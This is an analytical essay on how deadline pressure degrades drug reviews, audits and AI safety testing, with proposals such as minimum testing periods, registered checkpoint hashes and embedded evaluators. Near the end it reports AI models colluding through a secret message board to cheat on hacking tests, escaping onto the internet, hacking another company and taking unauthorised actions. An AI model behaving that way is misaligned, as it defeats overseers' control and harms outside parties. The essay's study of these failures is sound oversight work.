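Carpenter and colleagues then took 337 drugs from the years with deadlines and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the rest. The drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new black-box warning, which the FDA puts on a label for a serious danger, and 6.92 times the odds of being taken off the market for safety reasons. They also prompted more safety alerts. Manufacturers were somewhat more likely to stop selling them in a particular form, such as one size of tablet, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

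Carpenter and colleagues describe these figures as multiples of the probability, but they are multiples of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 10 per cent of the other drugs get a new warning. Their odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and 3.27 times that is 0.36, which corresponds to a probability of 27 per cent. So the risk would be 2.7 times as high, not 3.27 times. The two measures are closer for withdrawals because withdrawals are rare. But this also means that a few drugs can change the result a lot, so the figure of 6.92 is uncertain.

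A bigger difficulty with the comparison is that the FDA did not choose at random which drugs to approve near the deadline. Perhaps simple applications went through early and complicated ones took until the last month. If so, the drugs approved late might have caused more safety problems however long the FDA had spent on them.

Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. They also compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. The second comparison is more convincing, since difficult applications presumably took a long time in the 1980s too. But it isn't conclusive, because drugs and side-effect monitoring also changed over those years.

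### The disagreement with the regulator

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database to look for factors in a drug's review that predicted later safety problems. The study covered 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, companies had withdrawn 11 of them for safety reasons, and 30 had received new boxed warnings. The timing of the review predicted neither outcome. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, timing included how close the approval came to the FDA's target date.

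Two members of this team, Nardinelli and Lanthier, had also written the FDA officials' reply to the 2008 article. Both sides in the dispute had therefore already taken a position when they returned to the data.

Schick and colleagues had only 11 withdrawals to study, so they could hardly have detected even a large effect. Suppose the FDA approved a quarter of the drugs near the deadline. If the deadline made no difference, about three of the 11 withdrawn drugs should come from that quarter. If it doubled the risk, about four should. That difference is too small to tell the two cases apart. The 30 warnings are better evidence, but they are still few.

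Schick and colleagues conclude that reviewers could not have seen these problems in the data they had, so the problems may have been unavoidable. This is plausible for side effects too rare to show up in a trial, but less so for a dangerous dose or a harmful interaction with another drug, which a careful reviewer might notice.

Downing and colleagues studied a similar number of drugs, about 220, but counted more kinds of safety problem. According to the summary in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, they found 123 safety events over a typical follow-up of almost twelve years. Three were withdrawals, and the rest were boxed warnings and safety announcements. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many events as the others, after adjusting for other differences (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). According to a BMJ summary, 52 drugs were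 approved near the deadline, defined as within 60 days of it.

| Study | Drugs | Approval near the deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Last two months | Odds 3.27 times as high for new warnings, 6.92 times for withdrawals |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 | Closeness to the target date | No link with either |
| Downing and colleagues | About 220 | Within 60 days | 1.9 times as many safety events |

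The three tests are not independent, because many of the same drugs appear in more than one sample. The figure of 1.9 is probably the best guide, since it is based on the most events relative to its sample size and doesn't depend on a few withdrawals. The true figure could still be anywhere from a modest increase to a tripling, and harder applications may explain some of the increase.

### What the FDA's reviewers left out

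A rushed FDA reviewer can cause harm even when approving the drug is the right decision, because the agency also decides the dose, which patients should not take the drug, and what the label must warn about. Staff settle much of this at the end of the review, when the deadline is closest.

In 2003, the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff, who worried that they had too little time to review and debate applications. The inspectors had similar concerns. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the inspectors thought the deadlines made it harder to consult outside advisers and led staff to rush the wording of labels in the last stage of a review.

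The FDA's advisory committees are panels of outside experts who meet late in a review. Carpenter and colleagues looked at drugs approved between 1986 and 2006 and found that those with a deadline were significantly less likely to go before a committee than those without one. Drugs approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to go before a committee than drugs approved at other times, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Skipping a committee meeting can also mean less discussion of the drug's label, since all 26 such meetings about new drugs in 2008 discussed the label, and only two did so in a cursory way.

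This evidence is descriptive, and Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether skipped meetings or hurried labels caused the later safety problems. But it fits what the staff reported, and it suggests why a deadline could do damage even when reviewers had finished most of their work in good time.

### Approvals before Christmas

The FDA's official deadlines depend on when a company applies, so they fall throughout the year. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) looked instead at dates with no official importance, using 3,312 American applications and 4,871 approvals from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980.

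If regulators approved drugs evenly through the year, about 8 per cent of approvals would come in December. The actual share was 15 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in the three Asian countries.

Cohen and colleagues found no sign that any regulator had a quota to fill by the end of December. The FDA reports its output by financial year, which ends in September, so a quota would have produced a rush then. They concluded that reviewers were finishing pending work before the calendar year ended.

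To see whether this affected safety, Cohen and colleagues compared the number of adverse-effect reports for drugs that treated the same disease and were approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had 23 per cent more reports in the American data and 18 per cent more in the European data. These figures come from coefficients of 0.207 and 0.168 on the logarithm of the number of reports (e^0.207 is 1.23, for example). Cohen and colleagues round both increases to about 20 per cent.

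The standard errors imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 6 to 32 per cent for Europe and about zero to 51 per cent for the United States, so the American result is weak on its own. The true uncertainty may be greater, because a drug that treats several diseases appears several times in the data. If its reports are counted again each time, the study has less information than its thousands of observations suggest.

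Some other results support the idea of a rush. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more reported adverse effects in the United States but not in Europe. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10 per cent more reports. A difference in the kind of drugs approved in December would not obviously explain why reports per drug rose when reviewers were busier.

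Cohen and colleagues also tested two other explanations:

- Regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year. But December drugs were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in the part of the body's machinery they acted on. Allowing for the disease, the size of the market and priority status did not remove the effect.
- Companies might time risky applications to arrive on a crowded desk. To get an American decision in December, a company would apply in February for an ordinary drug and in June for a priority one. Drugs submitted on that timetable had no more reported adverse effects than others, and possibly slightly fewer.

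The second of these results can also be read as evidence against the main finding. If December reviews are worse, drugs due for a decision in December should have had somewhat more problems, because more of them would actually have been decided then, but they did not. The due date may have been a poor guide to the actual decision date, and the sample with application dates was smaller. But the drugs that regulators push through at the end of the year may also differ from other drugs in some way besides the quality of their review.

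Reports of adverse effects are also a rough measure of safety, since a drug taken by more people gets more reports. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this in the American data, and the effect remained. But their American reports begin only in 2004, so they leave out almost two decades of use for a drug approved in 1985.

They also estimated that rushed approvals cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. They multiplied 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports for an average drug, then took 20 per cent of the total to get about 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death, and applying that rate gives the 1,400 figure. Other assumptions gave estimates of up to 9,000 deaths.

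This estimate deserves little weight because a report is evidence only that someone suspected the drug, not that the drug killed the patient, and because the calculation assumes that haste caused the entire difference. Carpenter and colleagues had similar reports for withdrawn drugs but chose not to make such an estimate for deadlines, partly because so many adverse effects go unreported.

The estimate also leaves out the patients whom earlier approval helped. Cohen and colleagues point out that if regulators are normally too cautious, a hasty review might do more good than harm. AI developers could make the same argument for releasing a useful model sooner. But if regulators are too cautious, they should be less cautious all year, not only in December. Some people who had wanted faster approval also came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said "We have arrived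 in hell" after seeing campaigners and regulators work together to get drugs out faster.

### Why hurried reviewers tend to approve

Reviewers could also reduce their backlog by rejecting drugs, so rejections may surge every December. Neither study could check this because the FDA doesn't consistently publish information on the drugs it rejects.

Both groups of researchers nevertheless think pressure favours approval. An approval counts as visible output, but nobody can see the injuries that a rejection prevented. Companies and patients protest at once when the FDA rejects a drug, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. For the drugs that Downing and colleagues studied, the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. A missed deadline is certain and easy to measure, and it has quick consequences for the agency.

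Cohen and colleagues treat the decision as a choice between better information and costly delay. In a simple version, let q be the chance that another month's work would reveal a serious fault, b the blame that the reviewer would eventually get for missing it, and d the cost to the reviewer of missing the deadline. A reviewer who thought only of these costs would approve the drug now if:

q × b < d

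In this formula, harm to patients affects the decision only through b, which is small if the fault takes years to emerge and nobody can trace it to a hurried review. Most reviewers presumably care about patients for their own sake, so the formula exaggerates the pressure to approve. But it shows how that pressure could sway conscientious people without anyone asking them to lower the standard.

### Audits with fewer days

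The drug studies only compare decisions made at different points before a deadline. Accounting research shows what happens when somebody shortens the time allowed for everyone, which is closer to what AI testers complain about.

Large American companies must file an audited annual report within a set number of days after their financial year ends. In the early 2000s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, shortened this deadline from 90 days to 75, and later to 60 for the largest companies. Auditors therefore had to do the same kind of check in less time, by a date they had not chosen.

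Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that companies' reported profits became less reliable after their filing deadlines were shortened, and took this as a sign of worse audits. The decline appeared only where the auditor finished in fewer days than before, not at companies whose audits had always ended early. The effect was stronger among the smaller companies that had to file sooner, and stronger after the first deadline cut than after the second.

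Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners about which tasks time pressure makes difficult. The partners mentioned getting and checking complicated valuations, such as those of pensions and derivatives, and settling disagreements over corrections to the accounts. For these tasks, auditors have to wait for information from others or argue with the client, so working longer hours would only partly help. The recollections of 32 people are weak evidence, but they explain the pattern in the company data well.

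Two other papers found the same difference between large and small companies. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* looked for accounting errors that began just after the rules changed. These became more likely at the smaller companies when the limit fell to 75 days, but not at the largest ones after either cut. *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines* (Doyle and Magilke, 2013) measured how strongly the stock market reacted to the reports. The reaction weakened for smaller companies, which suggests that investors found their reports less useful, and did not change significantly for larger ones.

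The increase in errors at the smaller companies was temporary. Auditors may have learned to work faster, but errors declined after another set of rules required companies to test their internal controls, and those rules may have caused the decline instead. They also gave auditors more to do in the same period, so some of the original increase in errors may have come from the extra work rather than the shorter deadline.

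None of these studies observed an audit directly. Unreliable profit figures and weak market reactions are signs of a bad audit, but managers can cause both on their own, particularly if they were also rushed when preparing the accounts.

The shorter deadlines even affected companies that didn't have to meet them. *Unexpected Consequences* reports that these companies' audits took longer if their auditor had many clients with the new deadline. The auditors had limited staff and apparently assigned them to the clients with the tightest deadlines.

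### Shortcuts and early announcements

Company data can't show whether auditors broke rules, so researchers have mostly had to ask them. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) used data from practising auditors on what accountants call dysfunctional behaviour, such as signing off a step they have not completed. This behaviour became sharply more frequent as the auditors came to see their time budgets as almost impossible to meet.

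This is the most direct evidence here on situational violations, and it fits the Energy Institute's strict definition, under which the job can't be done by following the rules. Auditors apparently took far fewer shortcuts when a budget was tight but achievable than when it was impossible. The evidence is weaker because the auditors judged their own budgets, and someone who has cut corners may prefer to remember the budget as impossible.

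Pietsch and Messier (2017) cite an argument that deadlines may threaten audit quality more than time budgets, which limit the hours auditors may spend. An auditor who runs over budget can work unpaid or explain the extra hours, but neither will move a legal filing date.

Companies can create a different kind of pressure by announcing their profits before the audit is finished. If the auditor then finds a mistake, the company has to correct a figure that investors have already seen, and its share price may fall. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* describes an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend a correction when the company had already announced its profits. The researchers think the announcement led them to adopt management's goals.

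Because this was a controlled experiment, it avoids the main problem with the drug studies, where rushed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. However, the auditors were judging a made-up case, with no client or reputation at stake. In real audits the pressure could be stronger, but so could the fear of getting caught. The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the part of its board that oversees the accounts, took an active interest and kept in touch with the auditors. According to the researchers, most audit committees don't do this.

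### What AI testers could expect

If AI testers react to deadlines as these reviewers and auditors did, deadlines should do the most harm to the work that comes last. At the FDA, that work was getting outside advice and wording the labels. In AI testing, it is usually outside evaluation of the final model, checks on its safeguards, and repeat tests after a fix. The British institute's failure to check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards fits this pattern, although a single case could have other causes.

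Testers will probably also read borderline results more generously. The audit experiment suggests that this bias would be strongest after a company had publicly committed itself, for example by announcing a launch date or publishing impressive scores. Testers might still report an alarming result honestly but attribute a doubtful one to a fault in the test. OpenAI attributed its later, higher scores for GPT-4o's persuasiveness to a flaw in the method. It may have been right, but the experiment is a reason to have someone without a stake in the launch check such explanations.

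More faults should then be found after release. Researchers could in principle test this by counting how often developers correct a system card, add a safeguard or withdraw a model, and comparing the counts with the length of testing. They would face the same problem as Cohen and colleagues, since a model with hundreds of millions of users will attract more complaints than an obscure one. They would also face a new problem, because AI developers find many faults themselves, whereas doctors and patients report side effects to the FDA. A developer that stopped looking would therefore appear to have a safe model.

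Losing a day of testing probably does more damage when time is already short. In the audit studies, a shorter deadline did no harm to companies that had time to spare, and shortcuts multiplied only when the work became nearly impossible. Cutting a testing window from 20 days to 15 might therefore do little harm if the testers have their tools ready, while cutting it from five days to three, with the same tests to finish, could do a great deal. Evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the British institute also test models from several developers, so one company's sudden deadline could take staff away from another company's model, as happened with auditors.

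### Why the figures don't carry over

The findings that problems were 1.9 times as likely, or 20 per cent more likely, come from comparing drugs approved in the final stretch before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Most of these drugs had months of review, none had only three days, and no researcher compared a six-month review with a one-week one. It would therefore be wrong to apply either figure to rushed tests of AI models.

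FDA reviewers also judge evidence that already exists. Companies have usually spent five to ten years on human trials before the review begins, so a deadline limits only how long the agency can spend reading the results. AI testers have to produce much of their evidence during the testing window. If that window is shortened, they may collect less evidence as well as read it less carefully, so the effect could be larger than at the FDA.

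Other differences point the opposite way. Automated tests can do in a weekend what once took weeks, and a developer can change a model's safeguards the day after launch, while a drug company cannot change a pill that a patient has already taken. Developers also replace their models within months. If serious faults in AI models took as long to emerge as the typical safety problem with a new drug, most models would be replaced before their faults appeared, and nobody would connect those faults with the length of the test.

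A direct study would need far more AI models than exist. Suppose 10 per cent of models with long testing windows are later found to have a serious fault, compared with 20 per cent of models with short ones. Researchers would need about 200 models in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

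## What can protect testing time from a launch date?

Safety researchers who study rule breaking mostly advise managers to change the conditions that lead to it, because punishment does little when people can't follow the rule. Several proposals for AI testing take this approach, either by setting a minimum period that nobody may shorten or by moving tests away from launches. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also chose to delay some of their own models, though rarely to give testers more time.

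### Making the rules easier to keep

Evidence for this advice comes from the North Sea study of 182 operators that Reason cites. *Bending The Rules*, by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, describes the study in more detail. People were more likely to break rules if they expected to have to bend them to get the work done, saw chances to take short cuts, felt skilled enough to manage without the procedures, or had to solve problems as they arose because of poor planning. These four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in rule breaking, while supervision and punishment accounted for 20 per cent.

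A figure of 64 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) between the rule breaking that the four factors predict and the rule breaking that people report. So a researcher who knew a worker's answers about the four factors could make a good guess at how often that worker bent the rules. But fixing those four things wouldn't necessarily prevent 64 per cent of violations, because the violations may partly explain the answers. Someone who has often broken rules will expect to break them again, and may use poor planning as an excuse.

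The low figure for supervision may also be specific to Shell, whose companies the researchers studied. Hudson and colleagues write that Shell had already largely solved its problems with supervision and motivation, so more effort on them would not help much. A factor that hardly varies between people can't explain why some of them break more rules than others, however important it is. Similarly, a survey of testers at one AI company might find that the launch date explained none of the differences in their rule-breaking, because they all had the same date. AI developers might also gain more from supervision than Shell would have, since often nobody enforced their promises about testing.

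Hudson and colleagues recommend planning work better, improving procedures so that nobody needs to break them, and holding structured discussions in which staff explain what is going wrong. They rate punishment, bonuses for compliance and asking people to report rule breaking as less effective. They warn that reporting causes strain unless staff trust that nobody will blame them. The survey supports this ranking only indirectly, because it didn't compare workplaces before and after they tried each remedy. Reason similarly argues in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that managers should make following a rule more rewarding instead of adding penalties for breaking it.

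Hudson and colleagues also suggest asking people what they expect to have to do rather than what they intend to do, since most already intend to follow the rules. If they expect to break some, the manager should ask why, and why nobody has dealt with the cause. Before announcing a launch date, an AI company could ask its testers which promised tests they expect to drop. OpenAI's preparedness team knew a month before GPT-4o's launch that its time would be short, so it could probably have given a precise answer.

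Understaffing also causes situational violations, and companies can sometimes fix it quickly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April 2026. Extra staff help most when tests can run at the same time, and less when one step has to wait for another, as when testers need a fix before they can retest it. Even with good planning and enough staff, the people who want the launch still set its date.

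### Minimum testing periods

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who drew attention to the company's missing tests, has proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier models. He described the problem behind the proposal in a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. When he worked at OpenAI, a rival's decision to allow some use of its model without a safeguard gave OpenAI a reason to consider doing the same. Each company could argue that it added little risk because another was already taking that risk. Adler was talking about product policies, but a company could use the same argument to cut a week from its tests. If a minimum applied to every developer, none could gain an advantage by testing for less time than the minimum.

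*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) details how such a rule might work. A legislature would first set a waiting period of 10 calendar days and might later raise it to 90. During the wait, a developer could keep training a checkpoint and test it for safety, but staff could not use it for anything else. Wang thinks the period may need to grow because some faults take longer to find in more capable models, such as faults that arise when many copies work together or one copy works on a task for a long time. Her rule covers use inside the company, so a law would presumably also have to bar public release for the same period.

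The testing period starts when the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash changes, so a developer could not register one version and then use another. This would have prevented the argument over whether OpenAI's tested checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. But the auditor would also need some way to check which model the staff were using, because the hash alone would prove only that the registered version existed.

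The ten calendar days in Wang's rule include six to eight working days. That is far fewer than the 20 business days the European code gives as an example, but more than some outside evaluators have had. However, the rule gives the time to the developer, who could make outside evaluators wait until day eight.

Wang's rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer could not avoid the rule through a series of small improvements, because each new checkpoint would be compared with the last model that waited. Models below a fixed level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The weak point is measuring ability, because scores can rise a good deal when testers put in more effort. A developer that wanted an exemption would therefore have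 a reason to test lazily.

Developers would probably respond by registering checkpoints early and often, since filing a hash takes almost no effort. Wang wants them to take checkpoints throughout training, which would let testers start sooner. Registering early also fits Reason's advice, because a developer that complied early could use its model early. But a developer could register fifty checkpoints, test two of them properly and let the testing period pass for the rest.

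A worse response would be to avoid late repairs. Suppose testers find a moderate fault on the ninth day of a ten-day wait. The faulty model can be used the next day, but a repaired one would have a new hash and have to wait another ten days. Wang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, but only to deal with a specific incident, such as damage that another model is already causing. Ordinary repairs would not qualify. A shorter wait for small changes might help, but someone would have to decide which changes are small.

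Wang considered making developers stop training the next checkpoint as well. She decided against it because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints, and because unused improvements in training methods would accumulate during the delay.

Other writers on the forum LessWrong prefer different limits. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research, so that the public would know what the companies' researchers were working with. But this could make rushed testing worse, because needing to launch a model before using it for research would give a company another reason to launch early. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waiting periods with a cap on the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. They rate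 the cap as about as good or slightly better, and would ideally have both. A cap would help testers only indirectly, by making new models arrive less often.

### Testing during training

A waiting period for finished models can't prevent harm that a model causes during development, so some evaluators want outside testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a clever model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or the company's own tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had earlier made a similar case, adding that a powerful model could be dangerous even in storage because someone might steal it.

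Hobbhahn could point to what had just happened at OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, several of the company's models spent May and June 2026 swapping ideas for cheating on hacking tests through a secret message board, and eventually got onto the internet. Staff cleaned up the compromised system, but the models broke out again two days later. OpenAI realised this only after the AI company Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown models had hacked it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier. By that reasoning, another month of testing before the launch would have made no difference.

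Hobbhahn's argument is less convincing for misuse by the public. A criminal usually can't get hacking help from a model until the company releases it, so the release date still matters for that danger. METR also accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms.

Testing during training would move some work out of the busy weeks before a launch, but it could create new deadlines. If training has to pause until the testers report, thousands of expensive chips may sit idle, and managers will want a quick answer. If training continues, the model may have changed by the time the testers write up their results.

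The tests can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's models broke out during one. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but that none of them would solve the basic problem of containing something much smarter than the people who built the container.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who already works inside a company doesn't have to wait for access to a finished model. Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also had evaluators inside the company by the end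 of November. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

Embedded evaluators can follow a model through training, talk to the people who build it and notice when someone drops a test. Apollo Research also points out that many dangers depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that outsiders with a few days of access can hardly check these. Apollo has an interest here, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument.

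Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction. If testers report a month after the launch that they ran out of time, customers can't use the report to decide whether to wait.

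The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the evaluators' independence. A bank can't send its examiners away, because they work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably withdraw the invitation. Embedded evaluators may therefore still feel they need to stay on good terms with the company. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

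A law could make the evaluators' position more secure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), includes embedded evaluators among the five elements he wants in AI safety legislation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors could keep the register of checkpoints that Wang's proposal requires. But the companies will choose and pay them, and a shortage of people could also be a problem, since METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

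### The delays of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it feared that hackers could use the model to overwhelm human defenders. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" danger level for hacking. So OpenAI already had a worrying finding and wanted time to strengthen its security. The written danger level probably made the delay easier to justify inside the company, but it would not have helped if the tests had been too short to find anything.

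Postponing Astra's release did not give Apollo Research or the British institute the time they needed. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than five weeks after it announced the delay. Apollo still got only three days with it, and the institute did not finish its longer tests.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is harder to follow because it covered several delays. Johnson writes that the company delayed a model's release by six weeks. *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that the six weeks applied to training. The second version is more likely, because Amodei gave no release date in the passage Johnson quotes. He wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing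 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) likewise describes a pause to let safety measures catch up with development.

| What the company delayed | Announced | Length | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training | August | Two weeks | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | Nolan |
| OpenAI: release of Astra | August | Until 3 September | Hackers might misuse it | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
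| Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Around 1 September | Several weeks | Incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions | Nolan |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | November | Until its classifiers improve | Classifiers below the standard it wanted | Johnson |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one model | November | No length given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring | Johnson |
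| Anthropic: training of its newest model | November | Six weeks | To improve security and the model's alignment | The San Francisco Focal |

Neither company gave more testing as a reason except when it limited internal use of a model. In the other cases, something had gone wrong or a safeguard was not good enough. These decisions show that both companies can move a launch date when they want to, which weakens any claim that competition leaves them no choice. But the decisions don't show that either company would move a date because its testers wanted another two weeks and had nothing alarming to report.

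Anthropic also plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train later ones. This is close to Wang's idea, although Anthropic can end the trial at any time.

Amodei wants new laws to go further and has suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. The centre would have no product to launch, much like the FDA when it decided when Americans could have a Covid-19 vaccine. According to Johnson, Amodei would rather block training and use until safeguards are ready than limit computing power, because a block would reward companies for building safer technology. But a company that can resume work as soon as it passes a test will want to pass quickly, so the centre would also have to protect the time for that test.

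### What waiting costs

A delay costs more if a company needs each model to build the next. Suppose a developer finishes a model every ten weeks, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If its staff can build the next model without using the last one, the waits overlap. New models still appear every ten weeks, only later than they would have. But if they can't start on the next model until they can use the last one, the wait adds to every cycle:

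time between models = 10 weeks + waiting period

A ten-day wait would then lengthen the cycle by 14 per cent, a two-week wait by 20 per cent, and a 90-day wait by almost 130 per cent. Real developers fall somewhere between these cases, because staff can keep working with an older model. But even a short wait will slow them more as AI does more of their research.

A delay also makes customers wait for a useful model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay in the AI Futures Notes newsletter, adds that outside researchers can't study a model they don't have, and that society gets less warning of what AI can do. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and its own use of the model. The writer is tentative about this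 and accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term. These objections apply more to delays of many months than to a few extra weeks of testing.

A company that waits alone can also lose ground to its rivals. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, and Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic still became one of the leading developers, but few executives would choose to repeat the delay. A rule for every company would remove much of this disadvantage, except against competitors it couldn't bind.

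A delay before launch is wasted if nobody uses the time. When the FDA required two months of follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines, evidence accumulated as the weeks went by, because any side effects would appear in the volunteers, but a stored checkpoint produces no evidence until somebody tests it. After the training pauses in the summer of 2026, Adler told Nolan that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry, but that companies also had to use the extra time to put serious preventive controls in place.

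Wang mentions that a wait could end when a developer meets some condition instead of on a set day. The condition could be finishing a list of tests, but a company under pressure might shorten the list, just as TSB lowered its performance target. A fixed number of days is harder to weaken, but a developer could more easily waste the time. Legislators could require both a fixed wait and a list of tests, and have the developer publish the original list alongside the tests it finished.
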